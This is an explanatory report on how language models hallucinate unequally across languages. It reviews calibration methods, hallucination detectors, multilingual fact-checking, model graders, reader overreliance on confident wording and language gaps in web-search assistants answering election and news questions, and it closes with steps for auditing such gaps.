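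A method can give every language the same guarantee and still serve some languages worse. When Yao and colleagues tried the same method on gpt-6-luna, separate thresholds met the 90% target in every language on average. But a larger share of requests was handled automatically in English than in the worst-served language, and that gap grew from 30 to 51 percentage points, partly because the service rounds its probabilities. This version of conformal prediction also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a chatbot writing free text doesn't have.

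Multicalibration requires confidence to be calibrated within many groups at once, and it can be applied to free text. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about academic citations. These errors can cancel out, so the model looks calibrated on average. The groups may overlap, so one answer could belong to both the Tamil group and the medicine group.

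*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes an algorithm that finds the group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by how many answers it affects. The algorithm corrects those scores and repeats until the error for every group is within a set tolerance. For example, if 100 Tamil answers about medicine have a score of 0.8 but only 60 are right, it lowers their score to 0.6.

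Unlike Platt scaling, this can change the ranking, because two answers with the same original score can end up with different adjusted scores. In one example, a hallucination predictor for Qwen3-8B gave a set of answers about computer security an average score of 76%, and 75% were right. But only 50% were right where the model's reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the rest. Adding groups based on such features of the reasoning reduced the Brier error (the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) by 4.5% to 15% compared with using topics alone.

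Fedorova and colleagues grouped the data by topic and by features of the reasoning, so their results don't show how much the method would help across languages. The method's definition of success is also looser for small groups. The squared calibration error in a group must be no more than *α*/*μ*, where *α* is the tolerance and *μ* is the group's share of the data. A language that makes up 1% of the data can therefore have 50 times the squared calibration error of one that makes up half of it. To give speakers of smaller languages equal protection, a developer would have to collect more examples in those languages or set a stricter tolerance for them.

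## How well hallucination detectors work across languages

On short factual questions, some hallucination detectors work almost as well in Bengali or Urdu as in English, even though the models they check are far less accurate in those languages. But the detectors usually need training examples in each language, and they still miss more errors where the models make more. Fact-checking software and models that grade answers are often less reliable outside English. Readers of different languages also differ in how readily they trust a confident answer.

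### Three ways to detect a hallucination

An activation classifier looks for signs of error in the numbers that a model computes while it processes text, which researchers call activations. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a few thousand questions, and software marks each answer right or wrong.
2. For each answer, the software saves the activations in the model's last layer as it produces the first token.
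3. A small neural network learns from these examples to tell right answers from wrong ones.
4. When the model answers a new question, the network reads the activations and estimates the chance that the answer is wrong.

A consistency check uses the repeated sampling described in the previous section, so it needs no training examples or access to the model's internals. It assumes that a model repeats an answer it knows and varies one it is making up. A common version, SelfCheckGPT, takes the model's main answer and samples perhaps 20 more replies. It measures how likely the words of the main answer are, given the words in the other replies:

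score = 1 − exp(−*L*)

*L* is the average negative logarithm of the words' probabilities. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1. If every word has a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9, which suggests a hallucination. But this version compares wording, so a correct answer can look inconsistent if the model phrases it in several ways.

Semantic entropy avoids that problem by comparing meanings. It samples several answers, puts those with the same meaning into one cluster, and adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster. It then measures how widely the probability is spread:

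*H* = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *P*(*C*<sub>*k*</sub>) ln *P*(*C*<sub>*k*</sub>)

*P*(*C*<sub>*k*</sub>) is the share of the total probability in cluster *k*. Suppose a model gives 20 equally likely answers to a question about a county's capital. If 18 name one town and 2 name another, *H* is 0.33. If the 20 answers are split evenly among five towns, *H* is 1.61, and the model is probably guessing.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

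### Results in five languages

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods on four open Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For three of the five tasks, they translated about 2,500 short questions per task, on capitals, the countries where places are located, and official languages. Asked for the capital of Irion County, Llama 70B correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. The other two tasks used multiple-choice exam questions from Global-MMLU, which has no Urdu version.

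The table shows the models' average accuracy, followed by the average AUROC of an activation classifier trained separately for each model, task and language.

| Task | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77%, 0.79 | 64%, 0.75 | 32%, 0.71 | 28%, 0.74 | 26%, 0.70 |
| Countries | 78%, 0.84 | 51%, 0.90 | 34%, 0.76 | 28%, 0.82 | 27%, 0.79 |
| Official languages | 81%, 0.83 | 74%, 0.86 | 41%, 0.83 | 31%, 0.82 | 38%, 0.86 |
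| Science exams | 61%, 0.80 | 54%, 0.75 | 42%, 0.70 | 42%, 0.66 | – |
| Humanities exams | 66%, 0.79 | 56%, 0.75 | 46%, 0.66 | 42%, 0.62 | – |

On capitals and countries, accuracy in Bengali and Urdu was 45% to 90% lower than in English, depending on the model, while AUROC was only about 5% to 10% lower for most models. Datta and colleagues compare the two changes with a ratio:

TPHR = log<sub>10</sub>(|accuracy in English − accuracy in *L*| / |AUROC in English − AUROC in *L*|)

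*L* is the other language, and both measures are on a scale of 0 to 100. A TPHR of 0 means that accuracy and AUROC changed by the same number of points, and a TPHR of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC. For Llama 70B on capitals in Urdu, accuracy fell from 86 to 31 and AUROC from 80 to 71. The ratio is 55/9, or about 6, which gives a TPHR of 0.79.

Very high ratios are unreliable because they come from dividing by a tiny AUROC difference. Mistral 24B's accuracy on capitals was 51 points lower in Bengali than in English, while AUROC differed by 1 point, so the ratio was 51. When the classifier used the model's attention scores (numbers from the step that relates words to each other), AUROC differed by 5 points and the ratio fell to about 10. Changing only the training questions shifted AUROC by around 2 points, so a 1-point difference means little.

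The drop in accuracy on the factual questions may also be smaller than it looks. The software marked an answer right only if it contained the reference answer, so it rejected correct names with a different spelling, which are common when names are written in another script. For Llama 70B's answers about capitals, it agreed with a human annotator on 90% of 50 English answers and 82% of 50 Bengali ones. Most of its mistakes in other languages were right answers marked wrong, while in English it tended to accept wrong answers that repeated a name from the question. If every mistake followed these patterns, the true gap in accuracy could be about 21 points instead of 49.

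On the exam questions, the detector and the model lost about the same share of their advantage over guessing. Guessing gives an accuracy of 25% on four-option questions and an AUROC of 0.5. In the humanities, the model's accuracy was 41 points above guessing in English and 17 in Bengali, while the detector's AUROC was 0.29 above guessing in English and 0.12 in Bengali. Both advantages shrank by 59%, so the reassuring result applies mainly to the short factual questions.

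Datta and colleagues suggest that detectors work well across languages because deciding whether an answer is wrong is easier than producing the right one. A detector chooses between two options in every language, while the model has to choose from thousands of tokens. Alternatively, the classifier may have learned which places the model tends to get right. Each factual task used a single question template, and the classifier trained on about 2,000 examples of it, so it might do worse on more varied questions.

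The two sampling methods generally did worse. On questions about capitals, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.71 in English, 0.61 in Bengali and 0.59 in Urdu. On exam questions, both methods scored between 0.53 and 0.63 in every language, including English. Developers who can't see a model's activations, which is the case for most commercial models, therefore have weaker detectors in every language.

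### More errors get through

Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers in each of two languages. If 10 of every 100 answers are wrong in the first language and 50 in the second, users still receive 2 wrong answers in the first and 10 in the second. To leave only 2, the detector would have to catch 96% of the errors in the second language.

In the results on official languages, the average AUROC was slightly higher in Urdu than in English (0.86 and 0.83), but software graded 62% of Urdu answers as wrong, compared with 19% of English ones. If the detector caught 80% of errors in both languages, about 12 errors per 100 questions would go undetected in Urdu and 4 in English. A developer could catch more by flagging answers at a lower score, but that would also block more correct answers, which are already less common in Urdu.

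### Using an English detector in other languages

A classifier trained only on English worked badly in Datta and colleagues' tests, though this approach would avoid labelling answers in every language. The table shows average AUROC on capitals, using attention scores.

| Language tested | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
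| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The detector trained on English was barely better than guessing in Urdu. For Mistral 7B it scored 0.41, which means it tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. A single detector trained on all five languages did almost as well as separate detectors for each language.

Datta and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified example. Suppose one number inside the model is around −5 for wrong English answers and 5 for right ones, but around 10 for wrong Urdu answers and −10 for right ones. A detector can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly in either language, but if it learns from English that negative numbers mean errors, it will get almost every Urdu answer backwards.

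Kyriakou and colleagues' detector, covered in the previous section, did carry over to other languages. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) found that whether a detector carries over depends on the model. They trained detectors on English answers to TruthfulQA and tested them on answers to the same questions in Arabic. For Phi-4-mini, the English-trained detector scored 0.78, the same as one trained on Arabic. For Silma, a model built for Arabic, the English-trained detector scored 0.43 and the Arabic-trained one scored 0.79.

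Alansari and colleagues put the numbers from each language on a common scale before testing, which may have helped some detectors. Rescaling wouldn't help if the pattern were reversed, as in the Urdu example. A developer therefore needs some labelled answers in a language to check whether an English detector works in that language.

Synthetic errors take less work to collect than real ones. Thoresen and Smart generated them in 215 languages and trained detectors for 30 European languages, but synthetic errors can be easier to detect than real ones. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reported an AUROC of up to 0.986 in English and tested the same method on French, Bengali and Amharic translations. In one of its two datasets, the right answers were reference answers and a small Gemma model generated the wrong ones. A detector could score well by recognising Gemma's style, some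 of which might survive translation.

### Checking claims against evidence

Automated fact-checking compares a claim with outside evidence, so it can catch a falsehood that a model repeats confidently. *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025) divides the work into finding documents, selecting the relevant passages, and deciding whether they support the claim. Systems that retrieved evidence got the highest scores in both languages. Each step can fail separately, so a good model can still reach the wrong verdict in a language with little published evidence.

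Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, supplied the evidence in order to test only the last step, judging the claim. Two small models judged 190 claims in each language after reading a professional fact-checker's article from which software had removed the verdict. Shah also translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English.

| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
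|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 58% |
| German | 71% | 64% |
| Greek | 25% | 47% |
| Romanian | 18% | 34% |
| Greek, translated | 64% | 51% |
| Romanian, translated | 51% | 43% |

Translation raised Llama's accuracy by 39 points in Greek and 33 in Romanian, but Qwen's by only 4 and 8. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, also reports that models often judge claims more accurately after translation into English.

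These scores mainly measure how readily a model calls a claim false. None of the claims was labelled true, and between 57% and 95% were labelled false, depending on the language. A program that called every claim false would have beaten both models in English, Greek and Romanian. Llama's low score in Romanian may mean that it often answered "not enough evidence", which is less harmful than calling a false claim true. *Fair Fact-Checking* may have found much smaller gaps because it used AUROC, which isn't affected by a general tendency to call claims false.

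When Shah changed important details in the most relevant sentences of the evidence, Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80% to as low as 17%, about the same as in Romanian with unaltered evidence. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a model that follows altered evidence correctly will reach a different verdict. Replacing random sentences with unrelated ones lowered accuracy much less.

A fact-checker can also fail to give a verdict. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in several languages. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but returned no verdict on 43% of claims. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must cover only claims that received a verdict. GPT-4o therefore judged about 42% of all claims correctly. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 64% accuracy and gave no verdict on 10% of claims, so it judged about 57% correctly.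 GPT-4o is the better choice if a wrong verdict does serious harm, but it leaves many more false claims for people to check.

### Models as graders

Researchers often have one language model grade another's answers, because hiring native speakers for many languages is slow and expensive. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, checked whether five graders gave consistent verdicts across 25 languages. They used Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

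*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the verdicts, corrected for chance, averaged about 0.3. If chance alone would produce agreement half of the time, the verdicts agreed 65% of the time. Consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor training on more languages directly improved it. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a grader can be consistently wrong.

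Agreement with native speakers is a better test, but the results depend on what the grader has to judge. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) had models judge whether a reply complied with a request for misinformation or refused it. The models typically agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time, though agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo. Recognising a refusal is usually easier than recognising a false date or name, so agreement may be lower when models grade facts.

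Graders had much more trouble judging the quality of the language itself in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), their scores correlated with native speakers' scores at 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for language correctness, and the last correlation was not statistically significant. Graders also avoided extreme scores and ranked the Bashkir written by GPT-2, a 2019 model, above that of the newer YandexGPT-5-Lite, while native speakers preferred YandexGPT.

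*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) found a related weakness in more than 50 models across 30 languages. Most were near chance at spotting grammatical errors in difficult sentences written by linguists, and they more often accepted a bad sentence than rejected a good one. To grade translation without relying on the grader's knowledge of each language, Burkert and colleagues had each model translate an English text into the other language and back, and the graders compared the two English versions. A similar method could help with factual answers, but translation can introduce or correct errors.

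Few researchers check model graders in the languages where errors are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model graders in several languages or in a low-resource one. In 23, researchers compared the grader's scores with human judgments or known labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a grader for five languages but tested it against human ratings only in English. Another eight papers reported no such check, including three that graded low-resource languages. Lenient grading would also hide errors in the languages where models make the most, and the review cites evidence that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when human opinions differed, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

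### How readers respond to confident answers

When automated checks miss an error, the reader has to notice it. The model's wording can help, because "I think it's" suggests that the reader should check the answer and "It's definitely" suggests there is no need to. But *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer confident ones, which may teach models to sound surer than they should. The study covered only English and US participants.

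Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, extended this work to other languages in two experiments. First, they had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 exam questions in each language and state how certain each answer was. Then they recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each person saw difficult geography questions in both languages, along with the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

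The researchers estimated the risk from strongly worded answers by multiplying two rates:

risk = P(reader relies on a strong answer) × P(strong answer is wrong)

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong answers that readers relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strong answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
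| Strong answers that were wrong, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were also more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. Speakers of Japanese often hedge out of habit, so a hedge may be a weaker warning in that language. Developers can't assume that a translated hedge will make readers as cautious as the English phrase does.

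The table gives the risk per strongly worded answer, and the ranking can change when risk is calculated over all answers. GPT-4o used strong wording in 53% of its German answers and at most 41% of its Japanese ones. Averaged over all answers, the risk from strong wording is therefore about 5.1% in German, at most 4.8% in Japanese and about 3.1% in English. These figures exclude the risk from hedged answers, which Japanese readers also trusted more.

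The readers saw only the opening words of each answer, so the experiment measured their trust in the wording, not their ability to spot a false answer. Someone who sees the full answer might recognise a mistake, especially on a familiar subject. Rathi and colleagues also tested only high-resource languages, for which they could recruit enough people, so the risks for readers of Bengali or Urdu are unknown.

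## Language gaps in assistants that search the web

Web search lets an assistant look up facts that its model never learned. In Moayeri and colleagues' test, search almost closed the accuracy gap between rich and poor countries. But large gaps between languages can remain. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues found that six assistants with search enabled answered 71% of ordinary questions about US elections accurately and completely in English, and 55% in Spanish.

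An assistant that searches the web usually works in four steps:

1. The model decides whether to search and writes one or more queries.
2. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the assistant opens some of them.
3. The model chooses which pages to rely on.
4. It writes an answer in the user's language, often with links.

Speakers of some languages can get worse results at every step of a web search. The model may search in the wrong language, or the search engine may find fewer or older pages. The model may then rely on a page in another language that gives a different figure, or lose a detail in translation.

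### Choosing what to search for

*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 200 questions designed to need searches in at least two languages. One question required models to identify a town from descriptions of an unnamed church and an unnamed person. The database behind the test gave the church's name only in French and the person's name only in Serbian.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 70%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash the lowest, 34%. In about two-thirds of the errors that the researchers could classify, the model never covered all the languages it needed. It covered only some of the right languages in 38% of errors, switched to a wrong language in 22%, and just stuck to English or the language of the question in 6%.

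These questions are puzzles, so the results don't show how often ordinary searches fail in this way. *MARCA* (2026) compared web searches in English and Portuguese and found no consistent gap, with some models doing slightly better in Portuguese. It suggests that some models may translate Portuguese queries into English. That works if English pages contain the answer, but it can fail on questions such as who holds a post in the Brazilian government.

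A model can also skip the search. In the election test, only a third of the replies without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten such replies were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the model didn't search in most of these cases.

### Finding the right pages

Search tools can miss a page because it isn't in the language they handle best. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) tested this by translating the documents that AI research agents had to search. Even with a strong multilingual search tool, the agents' accuracy fell by about 16 to 23 percentage points. The accuracy of the best agent, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 65% to 49% in one translated set-up and 42% in another. Agents generally ran more searches after the translation, but didn't regain the lost accuracy. The translated documents should still have contained the answers, so the agents probably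 failed to find or use them.

Search tools also tend to favour English. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) measured the language preferences of a retriever, the component that picks out relevant documents, and found that it often favoured English documents over those in the language of the question.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found signs of the same bias in commercial systems. For 14 days in February 2026, they turned same-day BBC articles in six languages into 2,100 five-option questions. Six chatbots, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered them with web search. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79%. The averages for English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all between 89% and 91%, so not every non-English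 language had this problem.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of the errors, the chatbot had failed to find relevant content, and in another 33%, it had found a page on the right topic with different details. For example, the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors was 7% in a BBC Hindi article but 10% to 12% in English sources, and the English figure led to a wrong answer. Chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site for Hindi questions.

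The English figure in that example may be just as defensible as the Hindi one. The researchers marked answers against the BBC article, so some of the errors are disagreements between sources. But these disagreements can't explain the whole gap. Even if they were all counted as right answers, the published figures imply that about 13% of answers would still be wrong in Hindi, compared with 7% in the other languages.

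Search also helped GPT-5 less in Hindi, raising its accuracy by 15 points on the Hindi questions and 31 points on the US and Canadian ones.

Two features of the test may have widened the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, and chatbots did worse on these topics in every language. However, Hindi also trailed when the researchers compared only education stories. The researchers also sent every query from servers in the United States, where a search engine may rank English pages higher than it would in India.

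In some languages, readers get fewer links to check an answer with. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview three questions about mental health in seven languages. Answers cited an average of 12.3 sources in English and 9.2 in the other languages. Much of the difference came from answers with no sources. ChatGPT cited nothing in 33% of its answers in Twi, a Ghanaian language, and 23% of those in Japanese. Google cited nothing in 30% of its Hindi answers. Perplexity gave about the same number of sources in every language. Each percentage comes from only 30 answers, but the Japanese result suggests that a shortage of web pages isn't the only cause, since there are many pages in Japanese.

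The links that appeared often led to foreign sites. National sites, such as those ending in .jp, received 38% of the citations in Japanese and Spanish but 3% of those in Twi and Nepali. Some foreign sites have pages in the user's language, and counting these raises the share of suitable links for Twi from 2.5% to 38%. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, warns that the links don't show the whole search process. An assistant may have read pages that it didn't cite.

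Some assistants also have to operate the websites they visit. In *LoWAgent* (2026), GPT-6 Luna scored 84% on web tasks in English, but 9 points lower in Hindi, 11 in Bengali, 15 in Amharic and 16 in Urdu. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored between 1.5 and 7 points lower in these languages than in English.

### When pages in two languages disagree

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, tested how models choose between sources. They gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and the other in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. Then they asked, in one of the two languages, about a fact too recent for the model to have learned in training.

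When the English article lacked the fact, the five larger models, including GPT-5.5, found it in the other article about equally often whether the question was in English or the other language. Three small open models were 12 to 18 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the question was in English.

The researchers then changed the English article so that it contradicted the non-English one. All eight models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's version 56 percentage points more often when asked in that language than when asked in English. Swapping the two versions reversed the effect. GPT-5.5 then gave the English article's version 77% of the time in English and 20% of the time in the other languages.

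Two people can therefore get different answers from the same pair of pages. Ki and colleagues argue that the assistant should tell both of them about the conflict. They also retrained the three small models, which cut the gap from about 60 points to less than 2. But the training examples had to specify which version was right, and an assistant reading two web pages often can't determine which is right.

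This preference could help Hindi speakers if the search engine found the right Hindi page, because the model would probably follow it. But if officials corrected a voting guide in English and left an old Spanish translation online, Spanish speakers could get outdated information. *Where's Waldo?* doesn't measure how often pages in one language are older than those in another.

### Voting questions in English and Spanish

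The election test covered everything from the query to the final answer. De la Fuente and colleagues ran it for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. They asked six assistants 20 questions about each of ten US states, in both English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 replies.

For each state, 15 questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask, such as what happens if you forget your ID. The researchers used official sources to write reference answers to these. A language model then flagged possible problems in the replies, and seven analysts marked them. The other five were leading questions based on disputed claims, such as whether voting machines can be hacked.

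On the ordinary questions, 12% of English replies and 18% of Spanish ones were outdated or inaccurate. Another 16% of English replies and about 27% of Spanish ones got the main point right but were unclear or left out something important. This second group accounts for almost two-thirds of the 16-point gap in accurate and complete answers.

The gap varied widely between assistants. The table gives the share of accurate and complete replies to the ordinary questions.

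| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Gemini was almost as good as GPT-5.5 in English but far behind it in Spanish, so an English test would be a poor guide for a Spanish speaker choosing between them.

Some replies left out the option of casting a provisional ballot without ID. When asked simply whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the assistants gave a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Length doesn't explain the gap, since Spanish replies were at least as long as English ones. The mix of sources was also similar in both languages. This suggests that much of the gap came from how the models used the pages, though replies that cite the same kind of site can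 still rely on different pages. Literal translation made some replies worse by confusing polling places with county election offices.

Outdated rules caused errors in both languages. In Arizona, voters had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot. Every assistant except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days in at least some replies. ISD's Spanish total combines outdated replies with other inaccurate ones, so it doesn't show whether Spanish speakers received more outdated information.

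The language gap almost disappeared on the leading questions. The assistants refuted the disputed claim in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in only 4 of 300 English replies and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. News organisations and fact-checkers have covered many of these claims extensively. Refuting a claim also requires only one correct judgement, while a complete answer about voting must include every relevant deadline and exception. But Spanish replies were still less likely to direct users to official sources (69%, compared with 81% of English replies).

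The researchers ran each prompt only once, and assistants can give different answers to the same question. Each figure in the table comes from 150 replies, so GPT-5.5's 7-point drop is less certain than the overall gap. The comparison between Meta's assistant and the others is also weaker, because the researchers typed questions into Meta's chatbot by hand but reached the other five models through APIs, the interfaces that software developers use. The API versions may lack instructions and election safeguards that the consumer products have. ISD also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where errors are probably more common than nationwide.

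Democracy Reporting International's *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024) put ten questions to four chatbots in each of ten languages, and the answers were worst in Portuguese and Turkish. In Turkish, the chatbots often mixed in information about Turkey's own elections, although the questions were explicitly about the European Parliament. Gemini answered most questions in nine languages but consistently refused in Spanish. The questions concerned different countries, so the results don't isolate the effect of language.

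### News questions in 14 languages

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much broader test of news answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They used the free versions in May and June 2025 and rated 2,709 replies to a shared set of 30 questions.

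Overall, 45% of replies had at least one significant problem. Sources were the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of replies, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). These figures aren't comparable with ISD's, because an accurate reply could still fail for citing the wrong page. The assistants had also been told to use reporting from the journalists' own broadcaster where possible, which added another opportunity for error.

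According to the EBU's summary, assistants misrepresent news in every language, but the rate varies. Across the 23 combinations of broadcaster and language, the share of replies with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 8% to 40%.

It is unclear how much of this variation comes from language. The EBU warns that it didn't design the study to compare languages. Each combination covered only about 120 replies, and different journalists marked each set, so a high rate could reflect a strict team. The clearest difference between languages, and one that didn't depend on the journalists' judgement, was that replies in English were significantly more likely to include at least one source link. This matches the results on mental health and elections. Georgia's public broadcaster also reported that most answers relied on English-language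 summaries, even though the prompts asked for its own reporting.

The broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But a second international round doesn't seem to have appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the 2025 figures. Suzgun and colleagues have better evidence for comparing languages, because they marked answers in all six by the same rule. However, their multiple-choice questions can't show whether an answer lacks context. When they removed the answer options in a one-day check, average accuracy fell by about 16 points.

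### Supplying official data

Developers can reduce an assistant's need for web search by giving it official data directly. In a 20 October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now had voting information from the organisation Democracy Works for US users "across languages", covering registration, deadlines and voting locations. Democracy Works compiles the data with state and local election officials and monitors changes during the election period.

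This should help most with outdated rules and with replies that a model would otherwise write without searching. It may help less with missing details, because the Spanish replies in ISD's test left out more than the English ones even though both drew on similar kinds of sources. If the new data raised the share of complete answers by 10 points in each language, the gap would stay at 16 points.

The assistants' choice of sources is only weak evidence that official data would narrow the gap. On ordinary questions, GPT-5.5 took 95% of its citations from government sites and lost 7 points in Spanish, while Gemini took 38% from such sites and lost more than 20 points. But across all six assistants, de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between the mix of sources and accuracy.

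OpenAI's announcement gives no accuracy figures for any language, and ISD collected its replies four months earlier, so neither shows whether the new data narrowed the gap. The best test would be to ask ChatGPT the same questions in English and Spanish, with and without the data. Only OpenAI can switch the data off, but outside researchers could compare replies on topics the data cover with replies on topics they don't. They would need to use ChatGPT itself, because a model accessed through an API may not have the same data.

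Election officials can also help assistants that have no special data supply. De la Fuente and colleagues advise them to check their websites for old pages and outdated PDFs, and to make current information easier for search software to read. To help Spanish speakers, officials would have to do the same for their Spanish pages.

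## How to audit a model for unequal hallucination

An audit for unequal hallucination compares a model's error rates between groups and checks whether chance, bad translations or an unreliable grader could explain the difference. Each can create a false gap or hide a real one. For example, when Google researchers corrected the mathematics test in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, GPT-5's apparent gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2.

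The work has eight steps:

1. Choose the groups and the harm to measure.
2. Write paired prompts and have native speakers check them.
3. Add questions written locally for each group.
4. Decide how to score abstentions.
5. Check the grader against human judgements in every group.
6. Run each prompt several times.
7. Test the gaps.
8. Report the results for every group.

An auditor should settle the first four steps and the number of questions before seeing any results. Otherwise, they can easily end up choosing whichever unit or scoring rule gives the most striking gap.

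### Choosing the groups and the harm

Which replies an audit should count as errors depends on the harm it is meant to measure. In the election test by de la Fuente and colleagues, analysts rated each reply to an ordinary question as complete, incomplete, outdated, inaccurate or declined. The gap between English and Spanish was 16 points for complete answers but 6 points for outdated or inaccurate ones. An audit should lead with the 6-point gap if it is about false statements, or the 16-point gap if it is about whether people can act on the answers.

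They counted a reply as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. This definition is worth copying because tying omissions to a consequence stops graders from marking down every short answer.

The auditor needs to define each group exactly. "Spanish speakers" could mean voters in Texas or patients in Madrid, who ask different questions and use different words. When testing how a model responds to cues about who the user is, the auditor also has to choose the cue, because suggesting a trait through a name can give different results from stating it directly.

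### Writing and checking paired prompts

Even professional translators make mistakes that change the answer. In one of their German translations for *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, a mathematics problem about how many girls were not in the Girl Scouts became one about how many were. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two translations of a problem kept the number in "13 puppies" but dropped a detail about the puppies. All twelve models scored 0% on that round in both affected languages. Checking that the numbers match would not catch such an error, and the other automatic checks flagged good translations as readily as damaged ones.

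Errors like these lower scores in general. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) linked them to lower accuracy even after controlling for whether the model got the English version right.

Fluent machine translation can have the opposite effect. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, models scored higher on a language model's translations than on human ones in all 23 combinations of test and language. On a reading test, English scores were 15.3 points higher than Tamil scores with the human translation, and 6.2 points higher with the language model's. The language model's translations probably stay closer to the English wording, which is easier for the tested models. In an earlier test, reported in *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), translations by Google Translate lowered every model's average score,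 by between 2% and 34%. An auditor therefore can't assume which way machine translation will shift scores, and shouldn't use it for some languages and human translators for others.

One good check is to give a second native speaker only the translated question and the official source, and ask for the answer. If their answer differs from the reference answer, either the translation or the question needs work. Rechecking only the questions that models fail would miss some errors. Most models solved a German problem in which "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", and the researchers found the mistake only by reading the text.

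Native speakers should also check how the scoring software reads answers. In French, "2.000" means two thousand, and allowing for this raised GPT-5's French score by about 10 points.

Prompts that test a user cue need the same care. A speaker of the dialect should write the dialect version, and user biographies need the controls described earlier, such as a neutral text of the same length.

### Adding locally written questions

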